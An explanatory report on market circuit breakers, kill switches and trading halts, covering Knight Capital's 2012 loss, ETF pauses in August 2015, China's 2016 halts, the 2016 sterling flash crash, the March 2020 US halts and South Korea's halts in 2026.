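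This is partly because the halt did not operate for the first 15 minutes of the trading day. Shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 on Tuesday, passed $14 within minutes of the open. Under the original proposal, in the Federal Register's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2010), the exchange would compare prices only with trades after 9:45, so earlier jumps did not count. KCUR (2012) quoted a list of early swings that included Goodyear, up more than 10 percent, and Level 3 Communications, down 15 percent. Those swings narrowed within minutes, and neither company is among the five.

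The thresholds were also high for smaller companies. When regulators extended the halt to nearly all remaining shares in 2011, they kept the 10 percent trigger for large companies but set 30 percent for the additions, or 50 percent for those priced below $1, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Changes Relating To Expanding the Pilot Rule* (2011). Wide thresholds make sense for volatile shares, but they also let a faulty program move the price a long way before trading stops.

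The halt missed much of Knight's trading, mainly because it responded to prices and many of Knight's trades hardly moved them. The affected stocks included General Electric, Citigroup and Ford, whose order books are deep enough to absorb many mistaken trades. Of the 154 stocks affected, the SEC counted 37 that moved more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. A firm can ruin itself trading stocks with deep order books without any one price moving far enough to trigger a halt. The price bands that started in 2013 would have missed much of this trading for the same reason.

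Even if trading in one share had been paused, the router would have kept trading the other 153 and could have resumed trading the paused share five minutes later.

Exchange staff also intervened manually. Jason Weisberg, a floor trader, told Bloomberg that officials "put the brakes on" individual stocks and caught most of the anomalies very quickly. The officials may have limited some price swings, but Knight's loss shows that they did not control the source of those swings.

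Cancelling trades helped Knight very little. The exchange reviewed 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six, and only those at prices at least 30 percent from the opening price. This matches the threshold regulators had set in 2010 for events affecting more than 20 stocks. According to Mondo Visione, the exchange cancelled trades in Wizzard at $4.68 or more, which implies an opening price of $3.60. A purchase at $4.60 stood, though it was 28 percent above the opening price.

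Schapiro, still chair of the SEC, said the measures adopted after the Flash Crash had helped limit the impact. They did help other traders, who learned quickly under clear rules which trades would stand, and trading paused in a few runaway shares. The measures did not do the same for Knight. Cancelling many more trades would have reduced its loss, but it would have taken money from people who had traded in good faith and given firms less reason to install limits.

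### The rule Knight had already broken

The SEC already required brokers to have automatic stops. It had adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and most of it took effect on 14 July 2011, more than a year before Knight's failure. Under the rule, brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or similar venue, for customers or for themselves, must apply pre-trade limits.

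| What the rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| A block on orders that would take a customer or the firm past a pre-set credit or capital limit | Limits for some trading groups, but no firm-wide limit that could block an order |
| A block on orders with the wrong price or size, and on apparent duplicates | Checks on orders entering the router, but no adequate check on orders leaving it |
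| A written description of the controls | An incomplete document with some errors |
| Regular reviews of whether the controls worked | Reviews that never considered a faulty router |
| A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls complied | A certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply |

Nobody at Knight seems to have broken the rule deliberately. The SEC accepted that the chief executive believed the firm complied and that the wording of the certificate was a drafting error. The compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, a method that cannot reveal a missing control. They would have found the gap if they had asked what would happen if the router kept sending orders.

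Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million at Monday's market open. Knight restricted that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders without limit.

The rule requires only that the limits be "reasonably designed" and leaves the details to each broker. Brokers differ too much for the SEC to set one number for all of them. But a broker can then believe it complies until an accident shows that it doesn't. A limit is also weaker if it only produces a warning that a person can dismiss, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022.

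Knight agreed to pay $12 million, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported, and to hire an outside consultant to review its software and controls. The penalty was less than 3 percent of the trading loss. The risk of such a loss may not be enough of a deterrent to make a rule unnecessary, since Knight had strong financial reasons to connect its limits before August 2012 and had not done so. Others also bore some of the cost, because Knight's orders moved prices and some traders got worse ones.

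### Kill switches after Knight

In September 2012 four US exchange companies said they were ready to watch for unusually high volumes from their members and install kill switches, according to Markets Media. Kill switches were also prominent at an SEC roundtable the next month. In testimony printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Computerized Trading Venues* (2013), Eric Noll of Nasdaq said the exchange was helping to develop a kill switch based on "Peak Net Notional Exposure", a cap on the value of the position a firm has built up. Such a switch would not need a person to trigger it.

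An exchange's switch is a useful backup because it keeps working when the firm's own controls fail, and because the firm's staff do not have to find the fault first. Its usefulness depends heavily on how the exchange measures exposure. If the exchange had subtracted Knight's total sales from its total purchases, the $6.65 billion of positions would have appeared as $350 million, growing at about $130,000 a second. A measure that nets purchases against sales within each stock, then adds up the sizes of the resulting positions, would have grown 19 times as fast.

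Each exchange also sees only the trades made on its own market. A firm that buys shares on one exchange and sells the same shares on another has no net position but looks risky to both, which could trip a limit needlessly. A real problem can also go undetected if it is spread across several exchanges and stays under the limit at each. Robert Gasser, head of the brokerage ITG, proposed at the same hearing that a central clearinghouse monitor the whole market and have the power to disconnect a broker.

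The European Union requires kill switches by law. Under its 2014 directive on financial markets, MiFID II, firms that trade by algorithm must have trading limits and prevent mistaken orders. The detailed rules, in Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, took effect in January 2018. They require each firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it uses. At all times, the firm's compliance staff must have access to this function or be able to contact someone who does.

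Cancelling waiting orders would have done little for Knight on its own, because so many of its orders had already traded and the router kept sending more. Other parts of the regulation are more relevant to Knight's failure. They require a firm to be able to identify the algorithm, trader or client behind each order, which Knight's staff could not do on the morning of 1 August, and to have monitoring that raises alerts within five seconds of a problem.

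The regulation also requires a limit on how many times an algorithm can repeat itself. After a set number of executions, the system must automatically switch off and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. At Knight's average pace, a limit of 10,000 trades would have shut the router down in about seven seconds.

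## How halts performed under stress, 2013 to 2019

The limit-up/limit-down price bands that started in 2013 had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Asian share prices. They paused trading 1,278 times that day, according to SEC figures in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. That was about 30 times the daily average in 2025.

### 24 August 2015

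Selling began before US share trading opened. The E-mini fell to its limit of 5 percent below Friday's close, which paused it from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m. The SPY fund opened 5.2 percent down, was 7.8 percent down by 9:35 and had recovered past its opening price by 9:40, according to a summary of the SEC staff's research note in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. In the minutes after the open, trading volume in the largest companies was more than five times normal. Waiting orders near the best price were more than 70 percent below normal for those companies and more than 90 percent below for exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds.

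Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded products. The SEC counted 1,058 pauses in 327 of these products, an average of more than three each, and 220 pauses in other securities. About 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no pause. Other counts are higher. A Bats executive quoted in Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan 'Clearly Erroneous' Revamp* (2016) put the total at 1,529.

The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds on which investors could trade options. Its covering memo gives 90 as the number of funds whose trading did not pause, but the attached data show that 90 is the number whose trading did.

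| Pauses in one fund | Number of funds |
|---|---|
| None | 372 |
| One | 16 |
| Two to four | 24 |
| More than four | 50 |

Trading in one fund paused 11 times, for a total of at least 55 minutes. Only one of the 48 most heavily traded funds had a pause, compared with 66 of the 287 least traded.

Spreads differed greatly among three large funds that own the same S&P 500 shares. On SPY and Vanguard's fund, they were about six times as wide as usual. Trading in the iShares fund paused twice, and between the pauses its spread was more than 250 times its usual width. Traders could have estimated the fund's value from the E-mini, whose spread was only about 50 percent wider than usual. This shows that the trouble was in the iShares fund's own order book. It does not prove that the first pause caused the huge spread, since whatever set off the pause may also have driven away buyers.

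### Why pausing a fund can keep its price wrong

Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns. If the fund becomes too cheap, trading firms buy it and sell the shares. Large firms can also swap blocks of the fund for the shares, which locks in the profit.

When trading pauses only in the fund, firms cannot buy it at a discount, but the prices of the shares it holds keep moving. A firm that has already bought the fund cannot sell it until the pause ends, so its money is tied up when the next bargain appears. A firm that expects more pauses will want a larger discount before it buys.

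Arbitrage was already difficult that morning. The New York Stock Exchange opens stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38 percent of its S&P 500 stocks. Firms therefore had unreliable prices for many of the shares inside the funds. US rules also restrict short selling, the sale of borrowed shares, after a share has fallen 10 percent. The restrictions covered more than 2,000 securities that day, which made it harder to short the shares while buying the fund.

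The rules for reopening then held prices down. NYSE Arca, where most of the funds were listed, limited how far a reopening auction's price could be from the last price. Suppose a fund's shares are worth $50 throughout, but a rush of market orders pushes their price down to $40, where trading pauses. Suppose also that the auction limit and the price band are both 5 percent.

| Stage | Highest price allowed | Result |
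|---|---|---|
| First auction | $42.00 | The fund reopens too low |
| Price band after it | $44.10 | Buyers wait at the edge for 15 seconds, and the fund pauses again |
| Second auction | $46.30 | The fund reopens too low |
| Price band after it | $48.62 | The fund pauses a third time |
| Third auction | $51.05 | The fund reopens at $50 |

Even if everyone in this example knows that the fund is worth $50, its price takes three pauses and at least 15 minutes to reach that value. Two of the pauses interrupt the recovery. The real data show the same pattern. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, reports that 60 percent of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. Financial Advisor reported that the SEC's staff also concluded that Arca's limits had slowed the rebound.

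Late openings in New York cannot fully explain why funds fell further than the shares they owned. QQQ, a fund that owns the Nasdaq 100 shares, also fell much further than its shares, although every Nasdaq share opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses to a jump in trading volume and a withdrawal of waiting orders. Funds that moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause than otherwise similar funds, which fits a rush to sell the whole market.

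### The index that used Friday's prices

The market-wide halt did not begin that morning, although the shares in the S&P 500 had fallen by about 8 percent at current prices, more than the 7 percent threshold. The index uses each share's price on the exchange that lists it. Until a share opened in New York, the index used Friday's closing price, even if the share was already trading elsewhere. The index therefore fell by at most 5.2 percent. An 8 percent fall in every share would produce that figure if 35 percent of the index's weight were still at Friday's prices.

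The missed halt was probably good luck. It would have started within minutes of the opening and kept the market closed until at least 9:45, by which time SPY had recovered past its opening price. On a day of lasting panic, the same fault could have delayed a halt that people needed.

Price bands also did little to limit falls in the shares of some very large companies. Six of the 41 largest fell more than 20 percent below Friday's close soon after they opened, and trading paused in only one of them. The bands were twice their usual width for the first 15 minutes, and they were based on the opening price, which was already well below Friday's close.

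### What changed after August 2015

The SEC's staff published their analysis at the end of December, 18 weeks after the event. The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund companies, had already argued in *Traders, Start Your Engines* that the pauses had worked but that the exchanges had reopened shares by different rules. Some exchanges, for example, kept customers' orders during a pause, while others sent them back to brokers. The institute had an interest in blaming the exchanges rather than the funds, but the evidence on reopening supports its argument.

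Arca proposed wider auction limits within months. In November 2016 the exchanges filed a common procedure under which they all wait for the listing exchange's auction. It took effect a year later and has two other main rules:

- If too many buyers or sellers remain at the edge of the auction's price range, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and widens the range on that side.
- If the listing exchange cannot reopen a share because its systems have failed, the new price bands start from the edge price that led to the pause.

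Under this procedure, the $40 fund should stay closed until the auction can reach a price near $50, instead of reopening at $42 and pausing again. But its owners may have to wait longer for their first chance to sell.

Regulators and exchanges also discussed tying a fund's pauses to trading in its holdings. An SEC commissioner asked whether a fund should halt when many of its holdings have halted, according to Markets Media. The consultants who analyzed the day for the SEC raised the possibility of exempting a fund from pauses while most of its holdings are trading normally. Both ideas would keep a fund and its holdings either open or closed together. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* suggested a further market-wide halt based on the number of halted securities, which would not depend on an up-to-date index.

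### China's market-wide halt, January 2016

China introduced a market-wide halt on 1 January 2016 and suspended it a week later. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the rest of the day. The index fell past both thresholds on Monday 4 January, the first trading day, and again on Thursday 7 January.

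| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5 percent | About 1:13 p.m. | About 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading time since the open | More than 2 hours | About 12 minutes |
| Trading resumes | About 1:28 p.m. | About 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7 percent, market closes | About 1:34 p.m. | About 9:59 a.m. |
| Time from reopening to closure | About 6 minutes | About 2 minutes |

On the Monday, prices fell about nine times as fast between the first and second thresholds as they had before the first. On the Thursday they fell more than twice as fast, and trading lasted about 15 minutes in total. The securities regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said a magnet effect had led some investors to trade early as the index approached a threshold.

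The acceleration fits a magnet effect, as did the one before the second US halt on 27 October 1997. But panic selling can also accelerate without a magnet effect, and there was plenty of bad news. A weak manufacturing survey came out on the Monday, and a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire that week. On the Thursday, the central bank set an unusually low reference rate for the yuan, which investors took as a sign of a weakening economy.

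In the following weeks, with no market-wide halt, the index closed about 5 percent down on 11 January and about 6 percent down on 26 January, and it lost roughly a fifth of its value over the month. The halts therefore did not create the wish to sell. On both days, however, the index fell more than 5 percent but never reached a 7 percent loss. This fits the idea that the threat of closure sped up the earlier falls, though two days are very little evidence.

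The design gave investors good reason to sell quickly. Only 2 percentage points separated the threshold for a short pause from the threshold for a full closure, so an investor still holding shares when trading resumed in Shanghai might have had only minutes left to sell. The US rule has 6 points between its first two thresholds, and reaching the second brings only another 15-minute pause.

Buyers had little reason to step in during the pause. Chinese rules prevented them from selling shares on the day they bought them, so anyone who bought after the first halt had to hold the shares until at least the next day. Each share also had a daily price limit of 10 percent. As the index's loss approached 7 percent, many shares were already at or near their limits, and their owners could hardly sell.

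The first threshold was also too tight for such a volatile market. Falls of 5 percent were unusual in China but did occur, including later that January. Draus and van Achter, as summarized by Moise and Flaherty, argue that poorly chosen triggers produced runs in both China and the United States, because a trigger based only on price halts trading regardless of why people are selling.

Bad news probably explains most of the first 5 percent fall on each day. The circuit breaker's design played a much larger part in the market closures, and a magnet effect is the most likely reason prices fell the last 2 percent so fast. Individual investors did most of the trading in Chinese shares, so the episode is better evidence about how people respond to halts than about how trading programs do.

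### Sterling, 7 October 2016

No exchange can halt the whole currency market, because banks trade currencies directly with each other and with customers, as well as on many separate platforms. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange can automatically pause trading in currency futures, and one such pause in October 2016 may have worsened a fall in the part of the market that stayed open.

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, sterling fell nearly 10 percent against the dollar in about 40 seconds. Most of the fall reversed within ten minutes. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) reconstructs the fall and recovery from the records of a platform that handles 5 to 10 percent of spot (immediate) trading between the two currencies.

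| London time | What happened on the platform |
|---|---|
| 00:06 to 00:07 | Orders worth about £60 million wait near the best prices |
| 00:07:00 | Sell orders begin to outnumber buy orders |
| 00:07:15 | Sterling is down 1.8 percent |
| 00:07:17 | Almost no buy orders remain |
| About half a minute later | Orders return, then thin out again |
| Shortly after 00:09 | Buy orders nearly vanish a second time |
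| About 00:09:30 | The order book starts to refill |

Using sterling's past behavior, the researchers estimated that the observed selling should have moved the price by between 1.03 and 2.87 percent, depending on the assumptions. The first 1.8 percent of the fall is within that range, so ordinary selling pressure can explain it. The full fall was more than three times the upper estimate and needs another explanation.

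Central bank officials investigated the fall in sterling for the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Their report, *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), appeared 14 weeks after the fall. It found a combination of causes and gave much weight to the time of day. Investors who had sold options had to sell sterling as it fell to limit their own losses, and stop-loss orders may have added to the selling. According to the report's executive summary, reprinted by Trading Game, these pressures helped trigger the automatic halt in futures and used up the orders on the main spot platform. Firms that relied on prices from those two places then withdrew from the market.

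If a dealer's program relies on the futures price to continuously set its own prices and the futures price stops updating, the program can keep trading on the old price, offer a much worse one, or withdraw. With the currency moving several percent in seconds, withdrawing is safest for the firm, but it leaves fewer buyers for everyone who still has to sell.

The staff on duty outside London's working hours were poorly placed to help. The inquiry found that they tended to have less experience with sterling, lower risk limits and less knowledge of which algorithms suited such conditions.

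Dealers withdrew during the sterling flash crash. *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018), published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, covers about 30,000 trades in sterling-dollar derivatives. Dealers' activity fell from a normal £32 million a second to £0.2 million. That comparison exaggerates the withdrawal, because the normal figure is a whole-day average and the crash came at midnight. But dealers' trades with each other also fell from 61 percent of the market to 2 percent, which the quiet hour alone is unlikely to explain. Hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders took over most of the remaining trade, but they did not buy enough to stop the fall.

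It is less clear how much of this was due to the futures pause. Noss, Pedace and colleagues (2017) write in *The October 2016 sterling flash episode* that the unexplained part of the fall might support the idea that the pause amplified it. The 2018 article warns that it is difficult to judge how much the pause mattered, and the main spot platform also ran out of orders. In 2018 the authorities still could not say what had started the fall.

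A halt on one exchange does not always harm trading on others. The FCA's *Catching a falling knife* examines 51 halts in London-listed shares in 2014 and 2015. Rival exchanges could keep trading during each five-minute halt, but trading there largely stopped. Trading in dark pools, which hide waiting orders and take their prices from the main exchange, effectively stopped. Trading costs returned to normal soon after the London auction.

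Traders in London knew that an auction would produce a reliable price in five minutes, and most could wait that long. Many sterling sellers had to sell immediately to limit losses on other positions. Pausing the market that sets the price is therefore more dangerous when other markets stay open and some traders cannot wait.

### Judging what a halt does

The effect of a halt is hard to measure because halts start only when the market is already disturbed. After a violent move, prices are more volatile and trading costs are higher whether or not trading stops, so almost any halt will look harmful if researchers compare the halted share with a calm one. Comparing the same share just before and just after a halt may make the halt look helpful, because extreme prices often recover by themselves. The London study has this problem because it describes what happened around the 51 halts but includes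 no similar falls without a halt.

Moise and Flaherty compared the number of trading pauses from December 2012 to April 2013, under the old single-share halt, with the numbers in two later periods when the price bands were in effect.

| Average pauses per day | Old halt | Bands, summer 2013 | Bands, May to August 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies and heavily traded funds | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
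| Other shares and funds | 0.49 | Not covered | 29.19 |

The sixtyfold increase in pauses for smaller companies is little evidence of whether bands work better than halts, because the old rule stopped most of these shares only after a move of 30 percent or more, whereas the new bands were usually 10 percent wide. Many of the extra pauses also came from changes in the width of the bands during the day. More than a third occurred between 9:45 and 9:50, just after the bands narrowed.

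The study also measured how often prices came back after a pause, which would suggest a brief shortage of orders rather than real news. For large companies, 83 percent of pauses in 2013 and 87 percent in 2014 counted as reversals. Those percentages are based on only about half a dozen pauses in the first period and 16 in the second. The test also counted any price within 5 percent of the last trade before the pause as a reversal, so a share that fell from $100 to $95, paused and reopened at $94 would count even though it had kept falling. As with the Stop Logic pause of 2010, even a true reversal does not show that the pause brought buyers back.

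Moise and Flaherty found that in less than four months of 2014, smaller companies' shares had more than 4,000 straddle states that lasted over half an hour. A straddle state blocks trading on one side of the market without triggering a pause. Officials could order a pause, but the exchanges' records suggest that they never did.

*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) makes a closer comparison. From 1,513 Nasdaq pauses between June 2010 and June 2014, it uses the 195 with enough trading before and after. It compares each pause with moves of more than 5 percent within five minutes, in the same share and direction, between January 2009 and May 2010, when there was no rule to stop trading. There were 1,755 such moves, about nine per pause.

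They then compared changes in volatility rather than levels. If volatility rose by 300 points around a pause and by 200 points around the matching moves, they would attribute the extra 100 points to the pause.

| | Before the pause | After the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility | Higher for about 30 minutes | About twice as high, for about 30 minutes |
| Spread | About 10 percent wider, from 45 minutes before | About 20 percent wider, for an hour |
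| Orders waiting near the best price | About 25 percent more | Slightly more |
| Trading volume | Rises from about 20 minutes before | About twice as high |

Hautsch and Horvath interpret the extra volatility and trading before a pause as a magnet effect. They also found that traders became more willing to trade against the price move and left orders entered during a pause in place for longer than usual. Traders cancelled about 70 percent of those orders, compared with more than 80 percent in normal times. The pauses helped traders find a new price but did not calm the market.

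The comparison probably makes pauses look worse than they were. Until 2013, the rule paused trading in a share only after a move of 10 percent, but the moves used for comparison could be as small as 5 percent. Under the price bands, a pause also requires the price to stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, and many sudden moves would not last that long. The paused shares had therefore probably suffered worse disturbances than the comparison shares, and worse disturbances bring more volatility before and after. The researchers checked that volatility, spreads and volume were similar overall in the two periods, but individual events could still have differed in severity.

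The sample also leaves out any pause within two hours of another, so it cannot show what happens when a fund pauses, reopens and pauses again, as many did in August 2015.

Brogaard and Roshak, whose study Hautsch and Horvath summarize, studied the effect of having the rule by comparing extreme price moves before and after the single-share halt began. They included shares that had not paused, so the comparison captures any benefit from traders knowing that a halt is possible. Extreme moves became smaller, but prices also responded less fully to new information. Other market changes between the two periods could account for part of that result.

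Researchers can run the same simulated market with and without a halt, which gives them a comparison that is hard to find in real markets. Sandrine Jacob Leal and Mauro Napoletano did so in *Market stability vs. market resilience* (2019), using a model in which crashes arise from trading between slow and high-frequency traders. A halt that acted before the price could move too far greatly reduced volatility and eliminated flash crashes. A halt that began only after a large move did not reduce volatility, and it made crashes last longer.

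This supports the decision to replace the 2010 halt rule with price bands. But simulated traders can do only what the model allows, so a simulation will not produce a magnet effect unless its traders can anticipate a halt, and it will not reproduce the events of August 2015 unless it includes both funds and the shares they own.

On 28 November 2025, a data center near Chicago overheated, stopping CME's currency markets for about 11 hours. In *How resilient are decentralised markets?*, Barthe, Frei and Maag (2026) used the outage to study what happens to spot trading when the futures price disappears. Because no market panic had caused the halt, they did not have to separate its effects from those of a crash.

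Currency trading continued on other platforms and with banks, but it became much more expensive. Euro-dollar spreads widened eightfold, and those of non-bank trading firms widened almost thirtyfold, according to *CME outage exposed FX market's futures dependency, says SNB*. One of the main spot platforms, which CME also owns, failed at the same time. The researchers compared platforms, and currencies with and without CME futures, and concluded that losing the futures price mattered more than losing the spot platform, as Frei told a meeting recorded in the Swiss FX Committee's *Minutes* (2026).

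The outage makes it more plausible that the 2016 futures pause drove dealers away from sterling. But it cannot be used to estimate how much damage the pause did, because the outage lasted for hours on the day after Thanksgiving, when trading is often thin, while sterling's fall was over in less than a minute.

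## Market-wide halts and missed errors, 2020 to 2026

The US market-wide circuit breaker introduced in 2013 went unused for almost seven years, then halted trading four times in eight trading days in March 2020 as Covid-19 spread. At the SEC's request, the exchanges and FINRA later studied those days with advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Virtu and other firms. The findings appear in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The exchanges and FINRA were evaluating their own rule, but they had excellent data.

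### Four halts in eight trading days

| March 2020 | S&P 500 level that triggers the first halt | Index reaches it | Reopening begins | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 | 2,764 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | 8.0 percent down | 7.6 percent down |
| Thursday 12 | 2,549 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | 9.6 percent down | 9.5 percent down |
| Monday 16 | 2,521 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | 12.2 percent down | 12 percent down |
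| Wednesday 18 | 2,352 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | 9.8 percent down | 5.2 percent down |

All four halts lasted 15 minutes and followed a 7 percent fall in the index. The index did not reach the second threshold on any of the four days. On 12 March that threshold was 2,385.00, according to People's Pundit Daily (2020).

These were not machine-speed events. The E-mini had already hit its overnight limit of 5 percent before each of the three morning halts, so people had hours of warning. On all four days, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index reached the threshold.

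The halt was automatic for shares. A central data processor received a new value of the S&P 500 every second, compared it with the threshold and sent a message when the index crossed it. The listing exchanges then halted more than 9,000 securities. On 16 March this happened in the first second of trading, before most S&P 500 shares had opened on their listing exchanges. Unlike in August 2015, the index was apparently not stuck on old prices.

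The Chicago Mercantile Exchange did not subscribe to the processor's data, so its staff listened to the conference call and halted futures trading by hand, about a minute after the market crossed each threshold. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those gaps. That is far fewer than the 27,000 that high-frequency traders passed among themselves in 14 seconds in May 2010, but a minute's delay could matter a great deal on a worse day. Options exchanges also had to cancel about 5,000 trades that came in after the halts began.

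Reopening went smoothly, with every S&P 500 share trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On 9 March the index narrowed its loss to 5.5 percent before falling again, and on 18 March it fell further before rallying. Rising prices triggered most of the single-share pauses after the reopenings. Some exchanges widened the price range of a reopening auction in steps, the remedy adopted after August 2015. Trading in funds paused less often on those exchanges than on Nasdaq, which had not yet introduced the remedy for these reopenings.

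The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without harming it. The evidence is stronger for the lack of harm than for the calming effect. Opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as opening auctions had in January, so the halts did not drive traders away. Prices did become steadier after trading resumed, but three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually least steady, and prices would probably have steadied by mid-morning anyway.

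The exchanges recommended keeping the thresholds. Their one important change, in effect since October 2020, was to reopen futures ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, which gives share traders five minutes of futures prices to guide them before the stock market reopens.

### Whether the threshold pulled prices down

The group also found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. On 11 March the index fell 6.07 percent, then reversed without triggering a halt. On the four halt days it kept falling after trading resumed and settled at levels with no obvious connection to either threshold.

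This is a weak test, because it is hard to tell from where prices ended up how fast they fell towards the threshold. On three of the days, the market opened close to the threshold, leaving little of the approach to study. The most useful day is 18 March, when the index took more than two hours to reach the 7 percent threshold. Between 12:50 and 12:55 p.m., just before the halt, most groups of securities had about as many shares on offer at the best prices as in January, which suggests there was no rush to sell.

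On 16 March, the index also came within a percentage point of the second threshold before turning back. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, is consistent with this. Using detailed trading records from the four days, the federation reported that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. It has an interest in the result because its members run circuit breakers.

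Chen and colleagues reach a very different conclusion in their model, which has two kinds of investor who disagree about what shares are worth. The optimists borrow money to buy more shares. This is safe as long as they can sell a few shares whenever the price drops, because they can then always repay. Once trading stops, they cannot sell to limit their losses. They therefore have to sell shares and repay their loans before the halt, and the only buyers left are the pessimists, who will pay only the lower price they think the shares are worth.

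Suppose optimists think an index fund is worth $100 and pessimists think it is worth $90. The optimists hold most of the shares, using borrowed money, and the price is $97. If a halt were certain, the price would have to drop to about $90. With a 10 percent chance of a halt, it should drop by roughly a tenth of that amount, to $96.30.

Now bad news lowers both valuations by $1 and raises the chance of a halt to 50 percent. The fund would fall from $97 to $96 without a circuit breaker, but with one it falls to $92.50, halfway between $96 and $89.

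| | Before the news | After the news | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No circuit breaker | $97.00 | $96.00 | $1.00 |
| Circuit breaker | $96.30 | $92.50 | $3.80 |

The same news moves the price almost four times as far, and the fall itself makes a halt more likely. In the full model, volatility and trading rise steeply near the threshold, and large falls become more likely than large rises. A circuit breaker also generally lowers share prices, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the paper. Subrahmanyam's magnet effect came from investors hurrying to avoid being trapped with a large holding. In this model, the price also falls because the shares have to move to people who value them less.

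Chen and colleagues report that market data support these predictions. The length of the halt may reconcile them with March 2020. In the basic version of the model, trading stays shut for the rest of the day, which no borrower can risk. A borrower can more easily wait out a 15-minute halt. The students in Ackert's laboratory markets also treated short halts differently from day-long closures. On this reading, the 20 percent threshold could still have a strong pull, and the MWCB Working Group was right to draw no conclusion about it.

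In the model, a halt leaves investors worse off overall when they trade mostly to share risk, because it stops them from doing so, but it can help when much of the trading is irrational speculation.

Another theoretical paper, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, also finds a magnet effect and suggests triggering halts by volatility instead of price, which reduces the effect in its model. A volatility trigger would suit a sudden collapse like the one in May 2010. It would also be less likely to interrupt slow declines, which South Korea's rule did repeatedly in 2026.

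### South Korea's eleven halts in 2026

The United States appears to have had no market-wide halt since 18 March 2020. The S&P 500 came fairly close to triggering one on 4 April 2025, when it closed down 6 percent after President Trump announced new tariffs. On 5 November 2026 it fell 4.36 percent after a Democratic victory in the midterm elections raised fears of tighter AI regulation and less spending on data centers. The same news triggered a halt in the South Korean market within three minutes of its opening the next morning.

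If the KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, stays at least 8 percent below the previous close for one minute, the Korea Exchange stops trading for 20 minutes and then runs a ten-minute auction. A 15 percent fall brings another 20-minute halt, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. Futures and options trading stops too.

A separate halt, called a "sidecar", applies only to program trading, in which computers send orders for many shares at once. The exchange suspends program trading for five minutes when the main index future has been down at least 5 percent for a minute, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). A matching rule applies to rises.

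The exchange introduced its circuit breaker in December 1998 and used it on the KOSPI only six times before 2026. By 29 July 2026 it had done so nine more times, according to *4% 떨어진 건 일도 아냐” 밥 먹듯 사이드카* (문, 2026). *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화⋯'검은 금요일' 코스피 5000선 붕괴* (윤, 2026) reported that the halt of 6 November was the eleventh of the year.

English-language reports often give one fewer. The Yonhap news agency called the November halt the tenth in The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The likely reason is a slip in July, when it labelled the halts of both 13 July, in The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), and 28 July, again in The Korea Times, as the seventh. Eleven fits the dates. Two of the halts came before June, and the other nine were:

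| Halt of the year | Date | Time in Seoul | Time since the market opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 8 June | Shortly after 9:00 a.m. | Minutes |
| Fourth | 23 June | 2:33 p.m. | 5 hours 33 minutes |
| Fifth | 26 June | About 12:10 p.m. | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| Sixth | 7 July | 1:51 p.m. | 4 hours 51 minutes |
| Seventh | 13 July | About 1:28 p.m. | 4 hours 28 minutes |
| Eighth | 28 July | About 10:14 a.m. | 1 hour 14 minutes |
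| Ninth | 29 July | 12:32 p.m. | 3 hours 32 minutes |
| Tenth | 15 October | 12:38 p.m. | 3 hours 38 minutes |
| Eleventh | 6 November | 9:03 a.m. | 3 minutes |

Most of these falls were slow, and investors knew their causes. The Korea Times' *KRX issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) attributed the June halt to losses in US chip shares and fear of higher interest rates. CNA's *South Korea's KOSPI tumbles 8%, triggering circuit breakers* (2026) cited doubts that record earnings from AI would last. The halt of 13 July followed an exchange of strikes between the United States and Iran.

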